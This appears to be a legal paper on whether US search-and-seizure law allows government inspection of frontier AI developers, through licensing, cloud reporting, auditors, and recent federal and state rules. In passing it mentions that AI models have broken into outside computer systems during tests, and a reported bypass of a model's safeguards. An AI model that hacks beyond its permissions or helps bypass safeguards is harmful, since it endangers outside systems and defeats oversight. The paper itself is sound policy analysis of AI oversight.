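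The main dispute was over the word "necessary". Thompson said that Maine could protect its lobsters with less tracking, for example by recording positions less often or only in federal waters. The First Circuit replied that Maine had to show that it needed to search without a warrant, but that the method it chose only had to serve its aims reasonably. On that reading, an AI inspector who had shown a need for surprise would not also have to show that retraining a model was the least intrusive way to test it.

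The third condition was harder to apply, because a search that never stops has no time limit in the usual sense. The court thought the tracker made up for this by treating every boat alike, leaving officials no discretion, and recording only time and position. It compared the tracking to truck inspections, which have no fixed hours because trucks run day and night. The court gave little weight to *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's decision on phone location records, because that was a criminal case.

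Thompson asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argued on his behalf that Maine had trespassed on his boat, as police had trespassed on the car in *Jones*, and that *Burger* does not excuse a trespass outside working hours. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that *Burger* permits inspections but not surveillance. The Cato Institute's brief in *Thompson v. Wilson* added that attaching a device to someone's boat is a seizure, which a rule about searches can't justify.

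In the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Maine objected that Thompson had not mentioned trespass in the First Circuit, so that court had never considered it. The state also argued that *Burger* applies only once there has been a search, so it makes no difference whether a trespass or a breach of privacy made the tracking a search. On privacy, it pointed out that Maine law keeps fishing data confidential.

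The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 5 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). A refusal doesn't mean that the justices agree with the decision below. *Thompson* is also a weak precedent on which businesses count as closely regulated, because of the lobstermen's concession, and the First Circuit expressly left open whether *Patel* had changed that part of the law. The case is useful for showing how much monitoring a closely regulated business may have to accept.

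### Wheely v. City of New York: bulk reporting of rides

The second case did decide who qualifies as closely regulated. New York City makes car services file monthly reports of every trip, with the driver's licence number and the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. Wheely, a chauffeur company that markets itself on privacy, got its first New York licence in November 2025 and sued three months later. On 10 April 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court ruled for the city. The judge also rejected claims under the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026).

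Judge McMahon agreed that Wheely had a real interest in keeping its trip data confidential, enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply, but found that car services are closely regulated. Among other things, they must disclose their owners, have managers fingerprinted, post bonds and submit vehicles for inspection. The judge concluded that the city left "virtually no aspect" of the business unregulated and that car services pose risks to the public.

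The reporting rules met *Burger*'s conditions. The city had a substantial interest in passenger safety and in holding drivers to account. Issuing a subpoena for each trip would have defeated the purpose of industry-wide oversight. The rules applied to everyone in the same way and set fixed formats and deadlines. As a separate ground, McMahon held that a company could get review beforehand by suing in state court.

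On appeal, Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026) argues that driving people around is not intrinsically dangerous and that the industry has a limited history of regulation. The city has regulated taxis since 1937, but it introduced record-keeping rules for car services only in 1997, pickup reports in 2014 and drop-off reports in 2017. The city justified drop-off reports as a way to catch tired drivers, although it had said that almost no drivers work excessive hours. It could also work out how long a trip took from its start and end times, without knowing where anybody went.

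The reports contain no passenger names, but they can locate a pickup to within about three feet, which may be enough to identify someone who leaves from home. New York's 2014 release of taxi records showed how easily outsiders can identify passengers this way. Wheely also says that the city has passed trip data to other government bodies 42 times, including 13 times without a subpoena or warrant. The city official who handles public records requests said that her office had not released precise passenger locations to the public since she arrived in November 2021. Her statement didn't cover sharing within government, and Wheely disputes it.

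Wheely's supporters concentrate on how an industry qualifies as closely regulated. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says that the number of rules alone has never been enough, and that many of the rules on McMahon's list apply to most licensed businesses. The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues that an industry must be both intrinsically dangerous and pervasively regulated. Cato instead objects to the search itself, arguing that *Burger* allows a substitute for a warrant, but no judge could sign a warrant covering every trip that every company makes, indefinitely.

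The Second Circuit had not ruled on the appeal by August 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026) listed the case as pending, and no decision appears to have come since. The court has ruled on taxi trackers before, but the driver in that case lost because he had no protected interest in any particular cab (Chiem, 2016, *2nd Circ. Backs NYC's GPS Tracking Of Taxi Drivers*), whereas Wheely's claim is about its own records.

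The Second Circuit could also read "necessary" more strictly than the First. Cato cites the Second Circuit's decision in *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002), which held that officials did not need to search racetrack workers' dormitories without a warrant, because they could detect the doping of horses by searching other parts of the track. The court thus compared one method with another, which the First Circuit refused to do. Eleven weeks after McMahon ruled, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that even two hours of someone's phone location data deserve protection. *Chatrie* was a criminal case about an individual's phone, so it doesn't decide *Wheely*, but it makes passengers' movements harder to treat as routine business data.

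### Would frontier AI qualify today?

A court looking for a tradition of compulsory inspection, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Zadeh*, would not find one in AI development. State laws on frontier developers are very recent and rely mostly on disclosure and private audits, and federal testing is voluntary.

The amount of regulation also gives little support for treating AI development as a closely regulated industry. A car service in New York needs a licence, and the city regulates its vehicles, its drivers and its contracts with them, while a frontier developer needs no licence to train a model and no federal agency sets standards the model must meet. Privacy, employment and consumer laws apply to AI companies, but the Court in *Patel* refused to count rules of that kind because they also apply to nearly everyone else.

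The government's best argument is that AI development is dangerous, because AI models have already broken into outside computer systems during tests. A developer would answer with *Patel*'s remark that criminals can misuse almost any business. Most people use chatbots for harmless work, so the developer would say a model is more like a hotel than a mine. That comparison works for AI in general but much less well for a model that can break into computers by itself, because the danger then comes from the product as well as from bad customers. The government would do better to define the industry as only the development of the most capable models.

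Even so, the Supreme Court has never treated an industry as closely regulated just because it is dangerous. Each of the four industries it has accepted already had a detailed regulatory scheme and a statute that provided for the inspections. Congress has not enacted a comparable scheme for AI, and until it does, a court would almost certainly hold that frontier developers fall outside the exception.

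### A statute drafted to meet *Burger*

An inspection law written with these cases in mind might run as follows:

1. Coverage: a company needs a federal licence to train a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations, or to offer such a model to customers. The law covers nobody else.
2. Purpose: inspectors check whether covered models could help somebody attack critical infrastructure or build weapons of mass destruction, and whether the safeguards against this work.
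3. Schedule: each licensee gets four unannounced visits a year in working hours, and a further visit after any serious incident or to check that it has fixed a fault.
4. Scope: inspectors may run a covered model on the licensee's own machines with its safeguards off, retrain a copy there, and read test results and computing records. They may not remove the weights or open user records.
5. Discretion: a published manual sets the tests and limits each visit to ten days. Inspectors present a written statement of their powers on arrival and may not come at the request of police or prosecutors.
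6. Refusal: inspectors may not force their way in. The agency must ask a federal court for an order, and the licensee pays a penalty only if it disobeys the order.

The industry would qualify mainly because of the coverage clause. A licence gives developers the same notice of inspection that the gun dealer had in *Biswell*, and the high threshold keeps harmless businesses out. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, but that probably wouldn't invalidate the law, because the Court in *Dewey* allowed inspections of stone quarries under the same statute as coal mines without asking whether the two were equally hazardous. However, the agency could not use these powers on a dangerous model below the threshold.

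The stated purpose should easily meet *Burger*'s first condition. Nobody contested that Maine's interest in lobsters was substantial, and preventing attacks on power grids or hospitals is at least as important. The inspection schedule should also pass. The majority in *Patel* criticised the Los Angeles ordinance for setting no standard for which hotels police could search or how often, and contrasted it with the four visits a year in *Dewey*. Here every licensee gets the same number of routine visits, so officials can't single out a company they dislike.

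Of *Burger*'s conditions, the law is most likely to fail the second, which requires the government to explain why inspectors can't get a warrant first. The government would argue that it needs surprise because a developer with any warning could tamper with the evidence. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for hotels in *Patel* because police could get a warrant without notifying the hotel. An AI agency could do the same, and the paperwork would be light because there are only a handful of developers to visit. Maine's boat tracking was different because no one could apply for a warrant for every boat every minute.

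Congress could strengthen the case by making inspections less intrusive. Testing a model before its release does not depend on surprise, so the agency could schedule the test and make it a condition of the licence. Unannounced visits could then be short, with inspectors only comparing digital fingerprints to confirm that customers are using the model that passed. Or Congress could copy the lobster rule and have developers' computers report their training totals automatically. That would fit *Thompson* well, since the reports would be uniform and reveal only one kind of information, but the reliable meters it would need don't exist yet.

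Ten days of testing and retraining is a much heavier intrusion than inspecting a junkyard. In the First Circuit that might not matter, as long as the testing reasonably served the law's purpose. In the Second Circuit, a developer could cite *Anobile* and argue that inspectors should first try reading its test results. Leaving out user records avoids a more serious problem. The exception rests on the theory that people who enter a regulated trade accept inspection, but the developer's customers have not entered the trade. An order to hand over every prompt each month would closely resemble New York's trip-report requirement, except that prompts are more intimate, and after *Chatrie* the users might have their own claim.

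The manual limits discretion but could also make the tests worse, because inspectors need to follow up on what they find and keep the questions from the developer in advance. It would be safer for the law to fix the subjects, the length of the visit and the kinds of access, and leave the individual questions to the inspectors. Courts applying the third condition have worried mainly about officials choosing whom to search, when, and how widely, and the law would still settle those matters. The ban on visits for the police goes further than *Burger* requires, but it would help answer a claim that the inspections are really criminal searches. Wheely's complaints about data sharing show why developers would want the ban.

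The refusal clause comes from *Dewey*. A developer that objects gets a hearing before any penalty, and inspectors can enter only with a judge's order, so a court that declined to call AI closely regulated might still uphold the law as authorizing ordinary administrative searches. But the clause also lets a developer delay an inspection. Making licensees record fingerprints of their models and logs every day would reduce the harm from delay, but a developer would then have a good argument under *Burger*'s second condition that the fingerprints make surprise visits unnecessary.

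### Can Congress regulate its way into the exception?

The plan above depends on Congress regulating AI heavily and then citing the regulation as a reason developers have less privacy. Critics call this circular. A constitutional right is supposed to limit the legislature, and it can't do that if the legislature can shrink the right by passing more rules. Justice Brennan made this point in his dissent in *Burger*. New York required junkyards to do little more than register, pay a fee and keep records, and he thought few businesses would escape if that counted as close regulation. The Pacific Legal Foundation says almost all businesses are heavily regulated today.

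*Wheely* shows how the reasoning can become circular in practice. By the Chamber's account, McMahon counted the age of the trip-reporting rules themselves, and the fact that existing companies had not challenged them, as evidence of a regulatory tradition. On that reasoning, a city could impose an unconstitutional search and defend it ten years later by citing how long it had been in force.

Scalia's reply that people accept inspection when they choose the trade only partly answers the objection. It fits a gun dealer who applies for a licence under an existing law, but it fits the leading AI developers poorly, because they built their businesses before any such law existed and could avoid inspection only by giving those businesses up. A company founded after the law took effect would have a weaker objection.

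*Dewey* gives a better answer. If a legislature could never bring a new industry within the exception, any industry that had been unregulated would stay outside it permanently, however dangerous it became. To avoid circularity, the exception also needs a requirement that Congress can't satisfy just by legislating. *Patel* supplies one if courts take seriously its language about a clear and significant risk to the public. A law requiring a licence to cut hair, for example, doesn't make haircuts such a risk.

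On that approach, the New Civil Liberties Alliance is right to insist on both danger and dense regulation, and AI is one of the few new industries that might have both. The government would have to prove the danger with evidence about particular kinds of model, and judges would have to decide for themselves whether that evidence was enough. The government's task would be easier in courts that follow *Wheely* and look mainly at the number of rules, but the inspection law could then be overturned if the Supreme Court ever enforced the limits it described in *Patel*.

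## Inspection through cloud companies and private auditors

A government can also have private parties, rather than its own officials, inspect AI. For instance, it can order cloud companies to report customers who train very large models, or require developers to hire an outside auditor. The Fourth Amendment limits only the government, so the host's rights depend on whether the company or auditor acts for itself or for the government, and on how much officials examine afterwards.

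### Repeating a private search

The leading case on private searches is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found a tube containing plastic bags of white powder, and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that he didn't need a warrant. The employees' search was outside the Fourth Amendment, and the agent was virtually certain to learn nothing from looking inside that they hadn't already told him. The Court also held that the chemical test was not a search, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, much as a dog sniff reveals only whether drugs are present.

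Under the private search doctrine, officials can't go further than the private party did. *Walter* concerned boxes of obscene films delivered to the wrong recipient, who read the labels and held a film up to the light but couldn't make out the pictures. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a new search.

Suppose an engineer repairing a customer's cloud server comes across notes on training a model to design pathogens and sends them to the FBI. Under the Fourth Amendment, agents could read those notes without a warrant, but they would need one to run the customer's model, because the engineer hadn't run it.

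### When the searcher works for the government

The doctrine doesn't apply if the private party was acting as the government's agent. Lu sorts the federal appeals courts into three groups by how they test for this. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The First Circuit also considers how large a role the government had in starting and controlling the search. The Sixth and Eighth treat the private party as an agent if it performed a public function, the government compelled the search, or the two cooperated in it.

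Most of these tests depend at least partly on motive, and a company can usually give a business reason for its search. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had a business reason to look for child abuse images. But the Tenth Circuit held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that a party with private reasons can still be a government agent.

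The Supreme Court came closest to the problem of regulation in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to take blood and urine from crews after serious accidents and allowed, but did not require, tests after lesser incidents. The government argued that the optional tests were private. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to them because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and wanted to share in the results. The rules overrode conflicting state laws and union agreements, stopped railways from bargaining away the power to test, and gave the regulator a right to some of the results. A worker who refused a test had to come off the job.

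The railway workers still lost, because the Court held that both kinds of test were reasonable without a warrant or any suspicion of the individual worker. It cited the danger to the public and the fact that people in the industry already expected close regulation. So even if a court found that a cloud company was the government's agent, it would still have to decide whether the company's search was reasonable.

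### Reporting without a duty to search

Federal law on child abuse images shows how much Congress can require of companies without making them government agents. Online providers must report any apparent child abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. The statute does not require providers to search for these images, but most large ones do, by computing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file and comparing it with hashes of known images.

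Defendants have argued that a company with a legal duty to report searches on behalf of the police. Appeals courts have rejected this. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit pointed out that no statute compelled Google to compare hashes. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, 2025). In February 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also ruled unanimously for the state in a case about Google Photos (The Law Reporters, *Wisconsin Supreme Court*, 2026).

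The arrangement has a weakness, since a company that doesn't want to report anything can stop looking. De Mello Barreto notes that Meta reports images found on public Facebook pages but can't see those sent over WhatsApp because it encrypts them. AI companies could similarly avoid seeing reportable material by moving models onto users' own devices.

Congress could try to close that gap by punishing companies that avoid finding out what their customers are doing. The Cooper Davis Act, a bill on online drug dealing, would have required providers to report offences and banned them from deliberately avoiding knowledge of them. Park (2025) argues that this would push providers into large automated searches, and that identifying drug offences depends far more on context than identifying images does. *Skinner* would also make it harder to call those searches voluntary. The same objection would apply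 to a law that punished a cloud company for failing to notice that a customer was training a dangerous model.

### Files that only software has flagged

When a company is acting on its own behalf and its software flags a file that no employee opens, courts disagree about whether a police officer may open the file without a warrant. The Congressional Research Service (2022) thought this disagreement could affect any attempt by Congress to encourage providers to search more. The disagreement has since widened.

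In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit allowed police to open hash-matched files without a warrant. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the company had already carried out the search by matching the hashes, and the police only used the result. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Miller*. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), which concerned email attachments that nobody at Google had opened, and the Second Circuit followed *Wilson* in *United States v. Maher* (2024).

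Two 2026 rulings set out the competing arguments most fully. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google's software had matched all 156 files in an online account. Google's staff opened 31 of them, and a detective later opened at least three of the rest. The court held that she needed a warrant to open those. It compared an unopened file to a sealed envelope, which police can't open without a warrant however sure they are of what is inside. It also criticised prosecutors for producing no evidence about the accuracy of Google's software, which Google itself said could match images that were merely "very similar". The court still upheld Lowers's conviction, because the evidence used against him was found months later and by an indirect route.

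Four months later, the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) reached the opposite result. A Google employee had once viewed and classified the same image in a different account, so the court thought the software had only made a second look unnecessary. The court rejected other courts' comparison of a hash to the labels on the boxes in *Walter*, because a computer calculates a hash from the file's contents, whereas a label only describes them. Two different files will practically never share a hash by accident. The court also rejected the argument that an employee's look at one person's file can't reduce another person's privacy. It reasoned that a match shows that the two people have the same file.

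*Ackerman* was an easier case than *Wilson*, though the two are often counted together. The national centre had opened an email and all four of its attachments, only one of which AOL's software had matched, so it risked seeing private material that AOL had not examined at all. In *Lowers*, the centre's employee opened only the 31 files that Google's staff had already viewed.

The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning is persuasive for exact copies of an image that a person has already examined, but little in AI inspection involves such copies. A cloud company could compare the hashes of customers' files with the hash of a stolen model, but a thief who retrained the model even briefly would change its hash. Software that looked for similar models would lack the near-perfect accuracy on which the court relied. If a program flagged a training run because its pattern of computing looked suspicious, nobody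 would already have examined that model or any copy of it. The court expressly left open whether a private search needs some human involvement.

Lu reaches a similar conclusion about flagged training runs, and adds that officials have a better claim that they are only repeating a private search if an employee of the cloud company reviews the flagged run. But the more the company helps officials, the more it resembles their agent.

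Officials can avoid the difficulty by getting a warrant, and the Second Circuit observed that a hash match may well supply probable cause for one. The delay in getting a warrant would rarely matter when officials already have copies of the files. In *Lowers*, the authorities had the files for about seven months before the detective opened any.

The US Supreme Court has not settled whether police need a warrant to look at a file that a company's software has flagged. In January 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the warrantless viewing of a file flagged by Snapchat's software. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) calls the ruling narrow. The defendant petitioned the US Supreme Court in April, and the Court asked the state for a response, according to the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

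### The banking model

The second model, bank reporting, goes further by making companies keep records and send some of them to the government, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to record their customers' identities, keep copies of cheques, and report large cash transactions, which the regulations defined as those over $10,000.

A bankers' association, a bank and some customers challenged the Act, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Court said that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government could see them only through ordinary legal process. It also rejected the bank's objection to the reports, which went straight to the government, because they covered a limited class of transactions to which the bank was a party, and a company has no unqualified right to keep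 its affairs secret. The Court didn't decide whether depositors could object to the reports on domestic transactions, because none of those suing had said they made transactions that had to be reported.

Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that making a bank copy its customers' cheques was no different from making someone break into the customers' homes and copy the cheques there. Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that much broader reporting would raise serious constitutional problems, because at some point a person's transactions reveal their associations and beliefs.

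De Mello Barreto would use the banking rules as a starting point for monitoring AI misuse but doubts that their safeguards would be enough for chatbots, because conversations reveal more than payments do. Additional safeguards might include scanning only for a short list of catastrophic uses, sending the government only what the scan flags, and deleting records after a fixed time. Powell's warning has also gained force since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

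### Training runs, customer checks and scans

A duty to report large training runs fits the banking model well if it depends only on the size of the run. The cloud company is a party to the sale of computing and already meters it for billing. It would report only sales above a threshold, which would exclude small customers much as the $10,000 limit excluded most deposits.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which a business normally has. But as Lu points out, the draft didn't explain how anyone would determine what a model could do, and a company can't tell that from a customer's bill.

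Lu nevertheless thinks the draft would not have made cloud companies government agents, because it required them to report what they already knew but didn't require them to search for more. That seems right, but the same limit suggests the draft would have produced few useful reports, since a company that knows only how many chips a customer rented could report little about hacking.

Duties to identify customers are easier still to defend. A bank must check who is opening an account, and a cloud company could do the same before renting out chips. The company asks the customer for the information and can turn away anyone who refuses, so it doesn't need to look at the customer's files. The customer also knows what it is handing over. These checks raise constitutional problems mainly if the government wants to use them to link a name to what that person did on the rented computers.

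The major cloud companies monitor their machines for faults and security, but Lu found no public sign that they examine the models their customers train. If a statute required them to start scanning workloads, they would have trouble claiming a business reason for it. The Sixth Circuit's compulsion test would probably be enough to make the scanning government action, and the government's position would be weaker than in *Skinner*, where some of the tests were optional.

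An AI developer that scans its own chatbot's conversations is in a better position. Developers already look for misuse and ban accounts, partly to protect their reputation and enforce their own rules. A law that required them to report serious threats they found would closely resemble the law on child abuse images, as long as it did not require them to search or dictate what they searched for or how often.

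### What the November 2026 chip rule requires

The newest American rule in this area, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. It has been in force since 19 November. For years before that, the Commerce Department's position was that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could therefore still rent them.

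A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips that it knows will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

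Chip exporters and data centres must therefore find out where a customer has its headquarters, who ultimately owns or controls it (directly or through other companies), and how much computing it will get. An earlier rule, from January 2026, required similar checks on direct sales to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) says that the buyer must vet its own customers and that, if the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must identify intended remote users in certain countries.

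None of these questions requires anyone to open a customer's files. The November rule comes closest to requiring it, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A data centre that relies on the exemption needs some basis for saying that the customer's chips are running such a system and not training a language model. A written assurance might be enough at first, but accepting one that didn't fit the pattern of use would be risky. Under export law, "knowledge" includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so a company can't protect itself by not asking.

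This gives the rule some of the features that Park criticised in the drug bill, but a constitutional challenge would be difficult. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the foreign home of a man who was neither a citizen nor a resident of the United States. Foreign companies using foreign data centres would probably have no better claim. The rule is therefore weak evidence that Congress could require the same inquiries into Americans' use of American clouds. The questions about ownership and quantity, however, would probably be lawful even for Americans.

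### Lu's argument about encrypted content

Lu draws the constitutional line between measurements and content. A cloud company can report compute metrics, but if the law makes it open a customer's encrypted data, it acts as the government's agent and may be carrying out an unconstitutional search. In practice, the company would also have to stop offering confidential computing or build a way around it to open the data.

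Lu also argues from the First Amendment, which limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Courts allow the government to demand purely factual, uncontroversial business information if the burden isn't excessive, and chip-hours and payment details would qualify. An order to judge whether a model could be put to malicious use calls for an opinion, so Lu expects courts to examine it more strictly. Lu further argues that an order to write decryption software is compelled speech, because code is expressive. This argument is more doubtful, because a court could treat a decryption tool mainly as a functional device, even if its code also expresses ideas.

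*Chatrie* was decided after Lu's article and mostly strengthens its argument. Officers did not access Google's servers themselves. Google ran the search because a warrant required it to, and the Supreme Court still treated the result as a search by the police. It would be odd if the government could avoid that conclusion by replacing thousands of separate orders with one statute.

The dissenters' reasoning in *Chatrie* supports the opposite conclusion, as does Kerr's view of encryption for data the government already lawfully holds. A more serious difficulty for Lu is that a company has a weaker privacy claim than an individual like Chatrie, although its training data may contain other people's medical or financial records.

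*Skinner* shows that a court could accept everything Lu says about agency and still uphold the scan. The government would argue that it needed to find dangerous models before anyone used them and couldn't get a warrant without knowing where to look. But the railway workers in *Skinner* had jobs in a heavily regulated industry, and most of the tests followed an accident or a broken safety rule. Cloud customers include hospitals, newspapers and private individuals, and no accident or violation would prompt a scan of all their workloads. A narrower scan, limited to customers above a high computing threshold and reporting only whether a model met a published test, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. Lu's argument that compelled access is a search is stronger than the suggestion that it would be unconstitutional in every form.

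### Auditors hired under a legal duty

Under laws such as Illinois's, a developer must pay for an independent audit. The state compels the developer to admit an auditor, but the developer usually chooses the auditor, signs a contract with it and agrees on what it will see. No court appears to have decided whether an AI auditor hired under such a law is a state agent.

Financial auditing is the nearest comparison. American companies that sell shares to the public have had to hire outside accountants since the 1930s, and people don't ordinarily regard those accountants as government searchers. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), the Second Circuit held that a private association that polices securities brokers was not acting for the government when it demanded testimony from members, even though prosecutors were investigating those members at the time. The case concerned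 the right to silence, but it suggests that a legal duty to supervise an industry does not by itself make a private body part of the state.

In *Ackerman*, however, the Tenth Circuit held that the national centre for missing children, nominally a private charity, was either a governmental body or the government's agent. Congress had given it duties and powers that no ordinary charity has, including permission to receive images that are illegal for others to possess. If Congress named one organisation to audit every frontier developer and gave it special access to hazardous material, a court could easily take the same view of it.

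Between those cases, the answer would depend on how much of the audit the state controls. An auditor looks private if the developer picks it from a competitive market and it decides how to test the model. It looks less private if an agency assigns it, writes the tests, can demand a return visit, and receives the raw results. Receiving the results is especially important because, in *Skinner*, the regulator's claim to them was one reason the Court gave for treating the railways' tests as the government's.

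If a law only requires a developer to obtain an audit, a court might not need to apply the agency tests. It could treat the requirement as a demand for a report on the developer's own business, like the one upheld in *Morton Salt*. That reasoning works for the developer's test results and safeguards but fits users' conversations poorly, because users neither hired the auditor nor agreed to the audit. A cautious law would therefore exclude those conversations from the audit.

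### If the auditor reports only conclusions

A short report protects a developer's secrets, but it would not change an auditor's legal status. If the auditor is a state agent, any search happens when the auditor opens the files or tests the model, even if the auditor later reports very little.

Reporting only conclusions matters more if the auditor is private, because it limits what officials can do next. They may act on the report, for example by citing a failed test in a warrant application. But they can't use the private search doctrine to examine the model themselves, because the auditor's conclusions, like the labels in *Walter*, describe the contents without exposing them to view. The model is also still on the developer's servers, whereas the parcel in *Jacobsen* was already held by people who wanted the agent to see it.

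Officials might still get the auditor's notes. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), tax officials demanded the papers an accounting firm had prepared while reviewing a client's books. The Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for them and said that an independent auditor owes a duty to the public as well as to the client. An AI auditor who kept full transcripts would probably have to produce them under a valid subpoena, even if the audit law required only a one-page summary. To guard against this, a developer could insist that the auditor work on the developer's machines and take away only the findings, unless the law required the auditor to keep more.

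If a court did treat the auditor as the state's agent, a narrow report would also help show that the search was reasonable. The law would then need to give the developer a hearing before punishing it for refusing the auditor access, as *Patel* requires outside closely regulated industries. An annual audit can usually wait for that hearing, so the requirement would be a small burden on the state.

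## Access rules for frontier developers in the United States

No American statute now in force clearly lets officials test a frontier developer's model over the developer's objection. Federal testers rely on the developer's agreement, under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. California requires large developers to send safety reports to the state, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The federal government can use export law to take a model off the market, so a developer that refuses a testing request runs a risk. A Senate bill would go further than any of these rules.

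| Rule | Who gets access | What they get | Can the developer refuse? | On-site or weight-level inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, then "trusted partners" | Unreleased models, for up to 30 days before the partners get them | Yes | The order mentions neither |
| Export-control order to Anthropic, 12–30 June 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, since the order only cut off foreign users | No | None, though export law contains some inspection powers |
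| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office and the public | Risk summaries, incident reports and safety plans | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator and the public | Similar reports and plans | No | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | The Energy Department | The model and, on request, its code, training data and weights | No, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Weights, but no express right to enter premises |

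### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring frontier models' cybersecurity abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early.

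The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases, so a model could stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely.

The order doesn't define "access". It calls for protecting confidentiality and intellectual property, but leaves open whether officials may only query a model or may also examine its weights. It doesn't mention user records or visits to a developer's premises. An unreleased model has few users, so testing it exposes very little private information about the public.

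The framework might answer some of these questions, but the White House has shown it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People who attended briefings in August described parts of it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art capabilities" and pose "national security risks". It does not clearly define either term. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. That could mean the government holds a copy of the weights, or only that developers must secure their own servers.

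Officials also encouraged companies to share versions close to public release. These versions normally have safeguards, so officials would still need the developer's help to find out what the model can do without them.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework and the legal authority for it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government replied on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes the seven-page framework. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. The other 28 records are messages telling AI labs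 which partners officials had cleared to receive a model before its release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework.

The public may also learn less about test results. Officials told CAISI, the federal testing unit, to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. As Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in mid-October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests American models by agreement.

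### The export-control order of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

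The government was worried about a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards and using its hacking abilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's view. The firm knew of no earlier use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says this practice is not new but the breadth of this order is unprecedented. According to HEAL Security, the order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation about military-intelligence users. That regulation seems a poor basis for restricting every foreign national, including engineers working legally in California.

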